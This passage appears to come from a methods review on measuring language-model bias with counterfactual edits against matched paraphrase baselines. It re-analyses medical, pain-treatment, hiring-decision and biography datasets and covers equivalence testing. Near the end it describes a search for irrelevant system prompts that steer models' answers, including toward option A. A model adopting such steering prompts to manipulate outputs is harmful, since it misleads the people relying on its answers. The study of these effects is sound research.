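Subtracting the paraphrase's shift in log-odds from the gender swap's shift leaves only the effect of gender if the paraphrase shifts the log-odds as much as the wording part of the swap does. If the paraphrase shifts them more, the subtraction removes too much, and if it shifts them less, the subtraction removes too little.

### Why the size has to match

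Yang and colleagues tested whether larger paraphrases have larger effects. They had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, with between 5% and 60% of the tokens changed, then asked Llama-3.1-8B three yes/no questions about each patient. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed resources such as laboratory tests, probably because nearly all the answers were "yes".

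With 100 patients, a rise from 6% to 14% is only about two standard errors, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain. Longer paraphrases are also more likely to change the meaning by accident, which could explain some of the rise. Either way, a paraphrase that changes 20% of the tokens is a poor control for a gender swap that changes 3%. It would set the baseline too high, so a real effect of gender could look like ordinary sensitivity to wording.

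*PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a master's thesis at York University, compared a wider range of edits. One of its two experiments used 1,411 questions about sharing students' information, for example whether classmates may give a student's attendance record to the university librarian. The models rated each on a five-point scale from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable. The table shows the share of ratings that changed after each kind of edit.

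| Edit | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| One type of grammatical change, such as dropping "the" | 7.2% to 13.3% | 9.6% to 27.7% |
| One type of typing error | 12.2% to 42.9% | 42.2% to 90.5% |
| Rewriting in another variety of English | 30.5% to 47.8% | 39.7% to 78.9% |

Lacalamita concludes that the amount of text an edit changes predicts its effect far better than the type of edit does. The results for GPT-4o mini broadly fit this, but those for Llama don't. Adding or removing spaces changed 90.5% of Llama's ratings, more than rewriting the whole question in African American Vernacular English (78.9%), although the spacing errors affected only about 15% of the words. (The 90.5% excludes the two-fifths of responses to those prompts that had no valid rating.) The thesis also kept the rate of typing errors fixed, as Lacalamita notes, so the amount of change varied only when the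 type of edit did. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is better evidence on the effect of size because it used only paraphrases.

The thesis also shows that edits of the same size can have different effects. Doubled letters affected the same share of words as the spacing errors but changed only 45.1% of Llama's ratings. A stray space may split a word into more tokens than a doubled letter does. If so, measuring edit size in tokens would account for part of the difference. But token counts don't measure changes in meaning. Replacing "denies" with "reports" before "chest pain" changes about as many tokens as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly", but only the first edit changes the patient's reported symptoms.

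The position of the changes may matter too. In the MedQA experiment, the gender swap could change words throughout a question, whereas the paraphrase changed only one sentence. A stricter control would spread its changes in the same way and replace similar kinds of words. Pronouns are hard to match, because few words can replace "she" without changing who the sentence is about.

Large edits are difficult to match even by token count. Yang and colleagues report how often GPT-5.2 got within 0.5 percentage points of the target for their 400 patient paraphrases:

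| Share of tokens the targeted edit changes | Paraphrases | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 157 | 97.5% |
| 5% to 20% | 47 | 100% |
| More than 20% | 196 | 21.9% |

Nearly all the large edits made a patient's account more hesitant or more expressive. Some added so much text that the number of token changes was several times the length of the original. For the 58-token description of the woman whose arms ache when she sneezes, the expressive version changed 222 tokens and the closest acceptable paraphrase changed 142.

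Every mismatched paraphrase changed too little, which makes the baseline slightly too low. These mismatches can't explain why an edit failed to exceed the baseline, but they could contribute to a significant result. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning has the opposite effect and raises the baseline. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, so a researcher should check a sample of paraphrases for changed facts and report how closely the paraphrases match the targeted edits in size.

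### Adding a fixed sentence instead

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler control, adding the same irrelevant sentence to the start of every prompt. This doesn't require a paraphrasing model and leaves the patient's description unchanged.

A single fixed sentence can't match edits of different sizes. "A family member came with me to the appointment" is about ten tokens long, while the typical edit to make an account more hesitant changed more than half of the description's tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage at home, the hesitant version flipped 12 percentage points more answers than the fixed sentence did, but no more than a paraphrase of the same size. A researcher who had used only the fixed sentence might have concluded that the model was responding to the patient's uncertainty. For a gender swap that changes a single token, the fixed sentence is the larger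 change.

A fixed sentence also has the problem that Helm and Priebe found with shared rewordings. If the sentence pushes the model towards "no" for most patients, 100 patients no longer provide 100 independent observations. Using a different irrelevant sentence for each patient would reduce this problem.

A third option is to change the formatting, but this may produce a different baseline even when the number of tokens matches. Removing two colons in one of the FormatSpread tasks had a larger effect than most two-token paraphrases would, and in *POSIX* the type of question determined whether template changes or paraphrases mattered more. Yang and colleagues argue only that researchers should compare a targeted edit with some reference distribution, which need not come from paraphrases. A sensible control alters the text in the same way as the targeted edit. A gender swap replaces words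 inside sentences, so a paraphrase suits it better than a new separator does. If the targeted edit moves a patient's gender from a sentence into a labelled field, the control should move some other detail in the same way.

### Testing for a predicted direction

Divergences have no sign. A gender swap that always makes "yes" less likely can have the same average JSD as a paraphrase that raises the probability for half the patients and lowers it for the rest. When a researcher has predicted a direction in advance, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression that takes the sign into account:

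$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{baseline}} = \beta\,d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the log-odds of the answer of interest, taken after the gender swap and after the baseline edit. The indicator $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to a woman and −1 for a swap to a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. Because $d_i^2$ is always 1, the least-squares estimate is simply the average difference after reversing the sign for the swaps to a man:

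$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\left(y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

In the invented example, every swap to a man made "yes" less likely, and every swap to a woman made it more likely. For patient B, the log-odds are 1.39 after the swap and 0.20 after the paraphrase, a difference of 1.19. The five signed differences average 0.72, so swapping a patient to a woman roughly doubles the odds of "yes" ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$). If the researcher had predicted this direction, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the test on JSD.

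The gain can be much larger when the effect is small but consistent. Suppose rewording shifts the log-odds at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gender adds 0.1 in the predicted direction for every patient. With 1,000 patients, the expected regression estimate would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The average squared shift, which behaves much like JSD here, would exceed the baseline by only about 0.6 standard errors. If gender instead raised the log-odds for some patients and lowered them for others in no consistent pattern, the regression would detect no effect, however large the shifts were.

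Yang and colleagues also fit a second version, which uses the log-odds for the original prompt, $z_i$, as an additional predictor:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_i + \beta\,d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

This version combines the outputs after the baseline edit, coded $d_i = 0$, with those after the swap. Each prompt contributes two rows, so the standard errors have to allow for the correlation between them. In the experiments, the two versions gave nearly identical estimates. In both, a swap to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" in the biographies by about 0.5.

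Rewording alone can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction, so a non-zero coefficient may not reflect gender. In Lacalamita's thesis, spacing errors lowered GPT-4o mini's acceptability ratings by an average of 0.4 points and Llama's by 2.1. A study that only swaps men to women could mistake this kind of shift for an effect of gender. With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, a shift that is the same for both cancels out of $\hat\beta$. But a wording effect that reverses with the swap stays in the estimate. For example, if a model reacts to "he" being a more common word than "she", the regression can't separate this from a reaction to gender.

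### The positive and negative controls

Yang and colleagues checked the method with one edit that should have a large effect and another that should have none. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped for 87% of the 100 patients with Llama-3.1-8B and 96% with the 70-billion-parameter version. These rates exceeded the paraphrase baseline by 84 and 96 percentage points, and the effect was significant on all five measures.

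Phi was 1.67 lower after the swap than after the paraphrase for the smaller model and 1.92 lower for the larger one. The maximum possible difference is 2, which would occur if the paraphrase left every answer unchanged and the swap reversed them all. Mutual information was only 0.35 and 0.22 lower, because you can still infer the original answer from one that reliably reverses.

This control shows that the comparison can detect an obvious effect, but it is weak evidence that the comparison can detect subtle ones. The answer to a question about the patient's gender depends entirely on the words that the swap changes, whereas a bias in medical advice might shift a probability by a few percentage points. The simulation with known effect sizes is better evidence on whether the test can detect such small shifts.

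The negative control adds one year to the patient's age and keeps the same question. It flipped the smaller model's answers 2 percentage points less often than the paraphrase did, and its average JSD was only 0.004 higher. The one marginally significant difference was in KL divergence, which was 0.016 higher (p = 0.046).

This is probably a false alarm. With five independent tests at 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive would be 23%. The five measures use the same outputs, so the real figure is probably lower, but one marginal result still isn't surprising. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.01, and the result would no longer be significant. The excess is also only about 1/480 of the 7.67 from the positive control. None of the measures was significant for the larger model, or for either model when the baseline was the fixed sentence. In the smaller model,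 the fixed sentence flipped 6 percentage points more answers than the age edit did, which suggests the sentence is too strong a control for an edit of one or two tokens.

Adding a year to someone's age is a very small edit, so this check can't show whether the method produces false alarms for large ones. A researcher can test that by generating two independent paraphrases of each prompt, both matching the real targeted edit in size, and treating one of them as the targeted edit. Since neither paraphrase changes the concept, a valid test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about 5% of these comparisons. If the rate is much higher, something other than the concept is producing significant results, such as a rewording that many of the prompts share.

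## Published bias findings re-examined against a paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues applied matched paraphrases to five datasets used to study bias in language models. In four of them, most apparent effects of gender, race, age or tone were no larger than the effects of rewording. In the fifth, a small gender effect was clearly distinguishable from the effects of rewording. The five experiments differ considerably in size and design, so some of the null results are much stronger than others.

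### Gender swaps in medical questions

The MedQA experiment used two versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. Both are smaller models that the developer trained on the full model's output.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p | JSD, gender swap | JSD, paraphrase | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

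In the larger model, the gender swap flipped about 13 more of the 919 answers than the paraphrase did. That excess is about a fifth of the raw flip rate, and neither p-value would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four tests in the table. The results also don't show that only the larger model reacts to gender. The smaller model's excess was 0.8 percentage points, but its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could easily be 1.4 points, the same as in the larger model.

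Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that a patient's gender and tone influence language models more than they influence people. They took 100 patient descriptions, half about cancer patients and half from Reddit posts, and used a model to edit each one in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound more hesitant, and making the patient sound more expressive. Four models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as tests.

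Their evidence was that the mutual information between answers before and after an edit was higher for the students than for the models. This comparison has a weakness unrelated to paraphrases. Mutual information is low when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended resources. Students who split evenly between "yes" and "no" and change 20% of their answers would score 0.28 bits, while a model that answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer would score 0.08 bits.

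Yang and colleagues instead tested whether each edit changed a model's answers more than a paraphrase of similar size did. They used Llama-3.1-8B, as the original study had, but replaced Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.1-70B. They didn't test the original study's other two models, GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They also didn't show the paraphrases to people, so their results can't establish whether people answer more consistently than models.

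Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question in either model. The gender swap flipped at most one more answer in 100 than the paraphrase, and removing gender never flipped more answers than the paraphrase. The gender edits didn't significantly exceed the fixed-sentence baseline either, so the result doesn't depend on the paraphrases.

With 100 patients, though, flip rates can reveal only large effects. If the swap and the paraphrase had different outcomes for ten patients, the swap's flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by roughly 8 percentage points to pass the corrected threshold of 0.004. An excess of 1.4 points, as in MedQA, would not be detected. JSD is more sensitive, and the JSD for the two gender edits differed from that for the paraphrases by between −0.003 and 0.006. This is better evidence that any gender effect in these two models was small.

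### Style edits and the choice of null

Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests across all four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. Five were significant, all involving the expressive edit and the 8-billion-parameter model. The edit flipped answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. It also produced significantly higher JSD and KL divergence on that question and on whether to visit a clinic.

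The five measures describe the same outputs, so counting combinations of edit, question and model is more informative. Two of the 24 combinations showed a significant effect. Even these two effects may not be reactions to tone, because Gourabathina and colleagues told the editing model to add words such as "really" and "very". An ache that becomes "really intense" is a more serious symptom, and a doctor might respond to it differently too.

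Fourteen of the same 24 combinations were significant against sampling noise alone, but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline. The table shows these results by edit and model, with both sets of tests corrected in groups of 12.

| Edit | Model | Questions where the edit exceeded sampling noise | Questions where it exceeded the paraphrase on any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 8B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
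| Gender swapped | 70B | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender removed | 8B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender removed | 70B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| More hesitant | 8B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| More hesitant | 70B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| More expressive | 8B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| More expressive | 70B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two of the 12 effects that failed against the paraphrase baseline are apparent gender effects in the larger model. On the question about managing at home, the gender swap produced an average JSD of about 0.02 in both models, but the effect was significant only in the larger one. The larger model's repeated answers varied less than half as much as the smaller model's, and less variation makes a null based on sampling noise easier to reject.

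Part of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from differences between the tests. The sampling test compares sets of ten answers, while the paraphrase test uses next-token probabilities or majority votes. The paraphrase test also requires one divergence to exceed another, which is harder than showing that two sets of answers differ. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of rewording. They could do so by running the sampling test on the paraphrases as well. If the paraphrases exceeded sampling noise about as often as the style edits did, that would be direct evidence that rewording explains most of the 14 effects.

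### Race and pain treatment

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Ross and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of patient descriptions in which researchers can change the patient's race and gender, then ask a model whether to prescribe pain medication. It found racial disparities in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, with Asian men at the greatest disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 descriptions and eight patient groups, defined by four races and two genders. They tested all 28 pairs of groups for a difference in the model's average probability of refusing treatment. Five pairs differed significantly after correction, compared with seven in the original study. In three of the five, the model was more likely to refuse treatment to Asian men, by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

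They then tested whether paraphrasing a description changed the probability of refusal. The paraphrase effect was significant for four of the five pairs and for 18 of the 28 pairs overall. They take this as a reason to doubt that the differences are due to race.

However, two significant results don't show that the two effects are equal. Suppose changing the patient's race raises the probability of refusal by 10 percentage points in nearly every description, and paraphrasing raises it by 1 point. Both effects could be highly significant, although one is ten times the other. Conversely, the paraphrase effect for Hispanic and Asian men missed the corrected threshold, but that doesn't prove race mattered more than wording for this pair. The appropriate test subtracts one effect from the other for each description, as in the MedQA and MedPerturb analyses.

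Paraphrases may also be a poor control here. The prompt contained two solved examples in the dataset's standard wording, and paraphrasing the new patient's description made it less like them, while changing the patient's race did not. The mismatch may have affected GPT-2's answers, which could explain why even a slight rewording shifted them in a consistent direction.

Yang and colleagues did subtract the baseline in a separate regression, which compared Black and Asian men with white men. For GPT-2 Large, the estimated changes in the log-odds of treatment were:

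| Comparison | Paraphrase baseline | Fixed-sentence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black men and white men | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| Asian men and white men | −0.004 | −0.087 |

Only the −0.087 estimate was significant in the predicted direction, with the model treating white patients more often. This effect disappears with the paraphrase baseline, but that does not clearly show the finding was false. Every edit in this regression changed a white patient into a patient of another race, so any consistent shift caused by the control edit becomes part of the estimate. Switching baselines changes both estimates by 0.083.

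The gap between the two rows is 0.121 in both columns because the baseline cancels out. So with either control, GPT-2 was less likely to treat Asian men than Black men, in line with the original finding. The gap could still come from particular words and names, since all 50 descriptions use the same word for the patient's race. The baseline can't confirm or rule out a racial effect.

For newer models, the evidence of racial bias on this dataset is weak even without a baseline. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) also measured the probability of refusing pain medication and, according to Yang and colleagues, found no significant overall bias in eight models. In their own regressions, Yang and colleagues found none in Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B with either baseline.

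### Large shifts that fail and a small one that passes

DiscrimEval is a set of decision scenarios that vary the applicant's age, race and gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used it to audit Claude 2.0 and found discrimination both for and against some groups. Yang and colleagues gave 70 of the scenarios to the two Llama 3.1 models. They compared the profile of a 60-year-old white man with 14 others, each differing from it in one attribute.

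Some of the shifts were large. With the 70-billion-parameter model, changing the applicant from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But none of the 14 profiles differed significantly from a matched paraphrase on any measure in either model. The smallest p-value was 0.007, above the corrected threshold of 0.0036.

This null result is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. First, the tests ignore direction, while the 1.00 is an average of signed shifts. Paraphrases that raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered them in others could match its size without producing any average shift. Yang and colleagues say their regression applies less directly here because every profile is compared with a single reference. But their Q-Pain regression also had a single reference, so a similar test seems feasible.

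Second, the results form a pattern across ages. In the larger model, the average shift was −0.20 for applicants aged 70, −0.54 at 80, −0.58 at 90 and −0.72 at 100. Idiosyncratic reactions to wording would be unlikely to grow steadily with age. A single test for a trend would use this information, which is lost when each age is tested separately.

Third, 10 of the 28 combinations of profile and model had at least one p-value below 0.05 before correction. If no profile had an effect, the expected number would be between about 1 and 6, depending on how closely the five measures agree. All the profiles share one reference, so they aren't independent evidence, but the results don't look like pure noise. The shifts are also similar in direction to those for Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues say that a test of different models doesn't contradict the original result.

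In the contrary case, Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to classify 4,472 biographies collected for *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The biographies were divided equally between male and female professors and nurses.

With Qwen3-32B, a gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies, and the average JSD was 0.005 higher. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but neither would look alarming. The effect is clearer in the regression, where swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which reduces the odds by nearly 40%. Few answers flipped because the log-odds were usually far from zero. Their standard deviation was roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit can change the answer only when they are already close to zero.

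The estimate was also 0.49 with the fixed-sentence baseline. Unlike the Q-Pain regression, this one included swaps in both directions, so any general shift caused by the control edit cancelled out.

A half-unit shift therefore passed easily while a full-unit shift failed. The difference in tests can produce this outcome, but so can differences in the number of prompts and in how consistent the shift is from prompt to prompt. The figures below are invented, and every row uses the same signed test.

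| Average shift beyond the baseline (log-odds) | Standard deviation between prompts | Prompts | Standard errors from zero | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 70 | 2.8 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 70 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4,472 | 22 | Practically 0 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 4,472 | 17 | Practically 0 |

With 70 prompts, the smaller shift passes DiscrimEval's threshold of 0.0036, but the larger one fails because it varies so much between prompts. With 4,472 prompts, both pass. A shift may therefore fail to exceed the baseline because it varies widely between prompts, or only because the study was too small.

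### How much the null results can bear

The number of prompts may explain much of the contrast between the five datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts in each test | Corrected threshold | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Pain, pairs of groups | 50 | 0.002 | GPT-2 Large (2019) |
| DiscrimEval | 70 | 0.0036 | Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| MedPerturb | 100 | 0.004 | Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| MedQA | 919 | None | DeepSeek-R1 versions (2025) |
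| Bias in Bios | 4,472 | None | Qwen3 (2025) |

A gender effect exceeded the paraphrase baseline only in the two largest datasets, the same two for which Yang and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests. This pattern could arise if small demographic effects were common and the smaller datasets lacked the power to detect them, or if models associate gender with professions more strongly than with medical advice. These data can't separate the two explanations.

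The correction is sensible when a researcher runs dozens of tests, but with so few prompts it makes real effects easy to miss. A one-sided test that would detect an effect 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would detect it only about 44% of the time at 0.004. Researchers could avoid some of this loss of power by choosing one measure in advance and combining the three triage questions into a single test for each edit.

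None of the models dates from 2026, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. If newer models vary less under paraphrase, the baseline will be lower and a given demographic effect will be easier to detect. The effects may also be smaller, so both the positive and the null findings need to be retested before they can be applied to current models.

### Physicians as the comparison

In September 2026, several members of the MedPerturb team published a larger benchmark. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again reports that models are more sensitive than doctors to gender and tone. It used 6,232 versions of patient descriptions, five models and ten physicians. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on whether a patient should visit a clinic. An answer is correct if it matches the physicians' majority verdict on the original description.

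| Version of the description | Physicians | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 96.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 |
| Gender swapped | 91.7 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 79.1 |
| Gender removed | 91.6 | 88.1 | 59.5 | 76.8 |
| More expressive | 87.8 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 74.7 |
| More hesitant | 90.7 | 81.6 | 59.0 | 71.2 |

They repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, to exclude edits that changed the medical content. Averaged over the edits and questions, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. The physicians' stability is largely a result of the filter, which removes every case in which their majority verdict changed.

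The filter also can't separate sensitivity to gender from sensitivity to wording. A model that is right 90% of the time and flips a random 10% of its answers would lose nine correct answers in 100 and gain one. A harmless rewording that causes random flips would therefore lower such a model's accuracy.

The results for DeepSeek-R1-32B suggest that something of this kind happened, because four different edits all brought its accuracy down to about 60%. The two tone edits cover only some of the patients, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4o wrote all the edited versions, so a common feature of its rewriting could be responsible. Asking GPT-4o to paraphrase each description without changing the gender or tone would provide the missing baseline.

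Checking whether the models were less accurate for one gender also gives little support for a gender effect. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most accuracy gaps between originally female and originally male patients weren't significant. MedGemma-27B did worse on the originally female cases when judging whether a visit was needed. But it still did worse on them after the swap, when the text described those patients as men, so the gap seems to come from differences between the cases rather than from the stated gender.

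### Hidden hints and survey answers

The same problem affects research on chain-of-thought faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint that points to one option and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Yang and colleagues list this as a use of counterfactual prompting but don't re-analyse any such study.

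A suitable control would be a sentence of similar length that doesn't favour any option. Suppose this sentence flips 12% of answers on four-option questions, and the flipped answers are spread evenly over the other three options. About 4% of all answers would move to the hinted option by chance. This hardly matters if the real hint moves 40% of answers, but if it moves only 6%, up to two-thirds of those answers may have nothing to do with the hint. It would be wrong to call the reasoning behind them unfaithful for not mentioning it.

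Nguyen and Ahmad have a similar purpose when they compare differences between models on survey questions about values to the noise from sampling and rewording. Their baseline suits claims that two models hold different values, but a claim that one model's values change with the user's nationality needs a different control, such as a paraphrase of the sentence that states the nationality.

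## What a divergence above or below the baseline shows about a concept

Researchers compare a targeted edit with a baseline because they want to draw a conclusion about a concept. The usual conclusions are:

- If the edit changes the output no more than rewording does, the experiment is no evidence that the model distinguishes the concept.
- If the edit changes the output more than rewording does, the model uses the concept.
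- If prompts about two different concepts produce very similar outputs, the model treats the two concepts as one.

All of these sound reasonable, but each needs support that the divergence alone can't provide.

### When the edit doesn't exceed the baseline

If a gender swap and a paraphrase change about the same share of a model's answers, the comparison isn't evidence that the model reacts to gender. The model may still react to it, because the study may have had too few prompts to detect the effect. Yang and colleagues say this of their own medical experiments, and advise reading a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of the edit from that of the reference.

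More prompts won't help if the baseline is too wide. Suppose the new words in a gender swap shift the log-odds of "yes" with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the new gender adds an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is 0.5, because 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². If some paraphrases accidentally change the meaning, the baseline shifts could also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared shifts would then be equal, and a study of any size would find no excess over the baseline.

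The measure can also hide an effect. Kim and colleagues varied what an instruction emphasised and counted the items whose labels changed between instructions. This count is the same whether the labels move towards the emphasised answer or in random directions. In the biography experiment, a consistent half-unit shift in log-odds barely changed the flip rate, so a null result on one measure does not rule out an effect on another.

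### Showing that an effect is absent

To show that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the smallest effect that would matter. If $\delta$ is the true effect, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\; |\delta| \ge m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A:\; |\delta| < m$$

This is equivalence testing. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below $m$ and the other to show that it is above $-m$. Both tests are significant at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

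*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies the method to compressed models, which store their parameters with less precision to save memory. Developers often call such a model equivalent to the original because the two have similar accuracy, but any two models will appear equivalent on a small enough test. Singh examined 16 of these claims and found that the developers had not stated a margin in advance for any of them.

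For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true effect is zero, the required number of items is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.93 \times s}{m}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired items. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of items.

The MedQA result for the smaller DeepSeek-R1 model illustrates the difference between "not shown" and "shown absent". The gender swap's excess flip rate of 0.8 percentage points had a standard error of about 1.3, so the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 2.9 points. The data therefore rule out an excess of 3 points but not an excess of 1 point. If the true excess were zero, an 80% chance of ruling out 1 point would take roughly 13,000 questions, about 14 times as many as the experiment had. (If the only concern is whether the swap has a larger effect than the paraphrase, only the upper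 end of the interval matters.)

The margin should be based on the subject matter rather than the data. For a medical model, it might be a change in the advice given to one patient in 100. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight models with similar scores, because the gap between them and a more faithful group was 30 to 48 points. It repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

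Some researchers instead report the tightest margin their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this so the result doesn't depend on a margin the researchers chose. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) interprets such margins as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand how small an effect had to be to count as equivalence. If the bound is wider than any margin a researcher could defend, the result is inconclusive.

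Outputs that are equivalent on average can also differ on individual prompts. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose GSM8K scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. A gender swap could similarly remove a referral for women in some cases and add one in others, with an average effect of zero.

Equivalence to a paraphrase baseline also does not prove that the concept has no effect. In the example with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3, a large enough study would find the gender swap equivalent to the paraphrase even though gender matters. A stronger test would be to express gender in several ways, estimate its effect on the answer in each direction, and show that the effect is within the margin.

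### When the edit exceeds the baseline

A divergence above the baseline shows that the edit changed the model's output more than a typical rewording of the same size does. But the edit changes the wording along with the concept, and its words may differ from the paraphrase's in ways unrelated to the concept. For example, replacing "a 28-year-old woman" with "a 28-year-old nonbinary person" introduces a phrase that is rare in medical notes and more common in writing on other topics. A paraphrase that replaces one common adjective with another doesn't measure the effect of a rare phrase or a change of topic.

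A program could look up each word of a prompt in a table and add up the values to get the log-odds of recommending a clinic visit. If "she" has a value of 1 and every other word has a value of 0, changing "she" to "he" lowers the log-odds by 1, while a paraphrase that keeps the pronoun has no effect. The gender swap would always exceed the baseline, even though the program doesn't represent the patient's gender.

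Two more edits would distinguish this program from a model that tracks the patient's gender and lets it affect the answer:

| Edit | Does the patient's gender change? | Lookup table | Model that tracks gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient changes from "she" to "he" | Yes | Output changes | Output changes |
| "28F" becomes "28M" in a note without pronouns | Yes | No change | Output changes |
| The patient's doctor changes from "she" to "he" | No | Output changes | No change |

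A more elaborate table, with entries for "28F" and "mother of two" and rules for working out whom a pronoun refers to, could pass these tests too. With enough additions, the program would behave like a model that tracks gender, except when it met an expression nobody had anticipated. People who define the use of a concept by behaviour would eventually say that the program uses it. Those who define it by internal processing would want evidence that the different expressions lead to a common internal state, and that this state affects the answer. Measuring divergence can't settle that disagreement, but testing each new way of expressing gender rules out some simpler tables.

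Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, face the same problem when they ask whether models understand what users want, since a sensible answer can come from surface cues. They require the output to stay the same when the wording changes and to change when the intent does. To measure both, they give each response a value $v$ and divide its variance into three parts:

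$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_I\big(\mathbb{E}[v\,|\,I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_I\big[\text{Var}_{p|I}(\mathbb{E}[v\,|\,p])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(v\,|\,p)\big]}_{\text{repeated answers}}$$

Here $I$ is the intent and $p$ is a prompt that expresses it. The different wordings came from translating each prompt through a series of languages and back into English. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had a higher share of variance due to intent, but the gains were uneven and often modest. A high share doesn't rule out a lookup table, though. If "she" is still in the prompt after every translation, the program above would have no variance due to wording.

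The opposite case is a model that identifies the patient's gender correctly in every prompt and always adds 0.3 to the log-odds for women, but is so sensitive to format that any edit, including a gender swap, also shifts its log-odds at random with a standard deviation of 3. This model uses the concept, but the effect is small compared with the baseline. A test that takes direction into account would need about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while a test on squared shifts, which ignores direction, would need about 250,000. Whether a model detectably exceeds the baseline therefore doesn't settle whether it uses the concept.

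### Irrelevant text that steers answers

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for system prompts that had no apparent connection with a task but still changed how a model performed it. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and a filter rejected those with words related to the task, such as "calculate" for mathematics problems. The search kept the five best candidates, generated 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. Batorski and colleagues chose a winner on separate validation questions and tested it on new ones.

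With the winning irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best standard prompting method and 68.0% for a program that optimised a relevant prompt for each task. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best alternative. Some of the large model's gain may come from better-formatted answers, since its GSM8K scores of 47% to 83% with standard prompts seem low for school-level word problems.

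The same search also found prompts that made models favour option A. The table gives the percentage of "A" answers on GPQA. The meaningless prompts were mostly random strings, with enough English to specify the form of the answer.

| Model | Told to pick the first answer | Prompt found by search | Meaningless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
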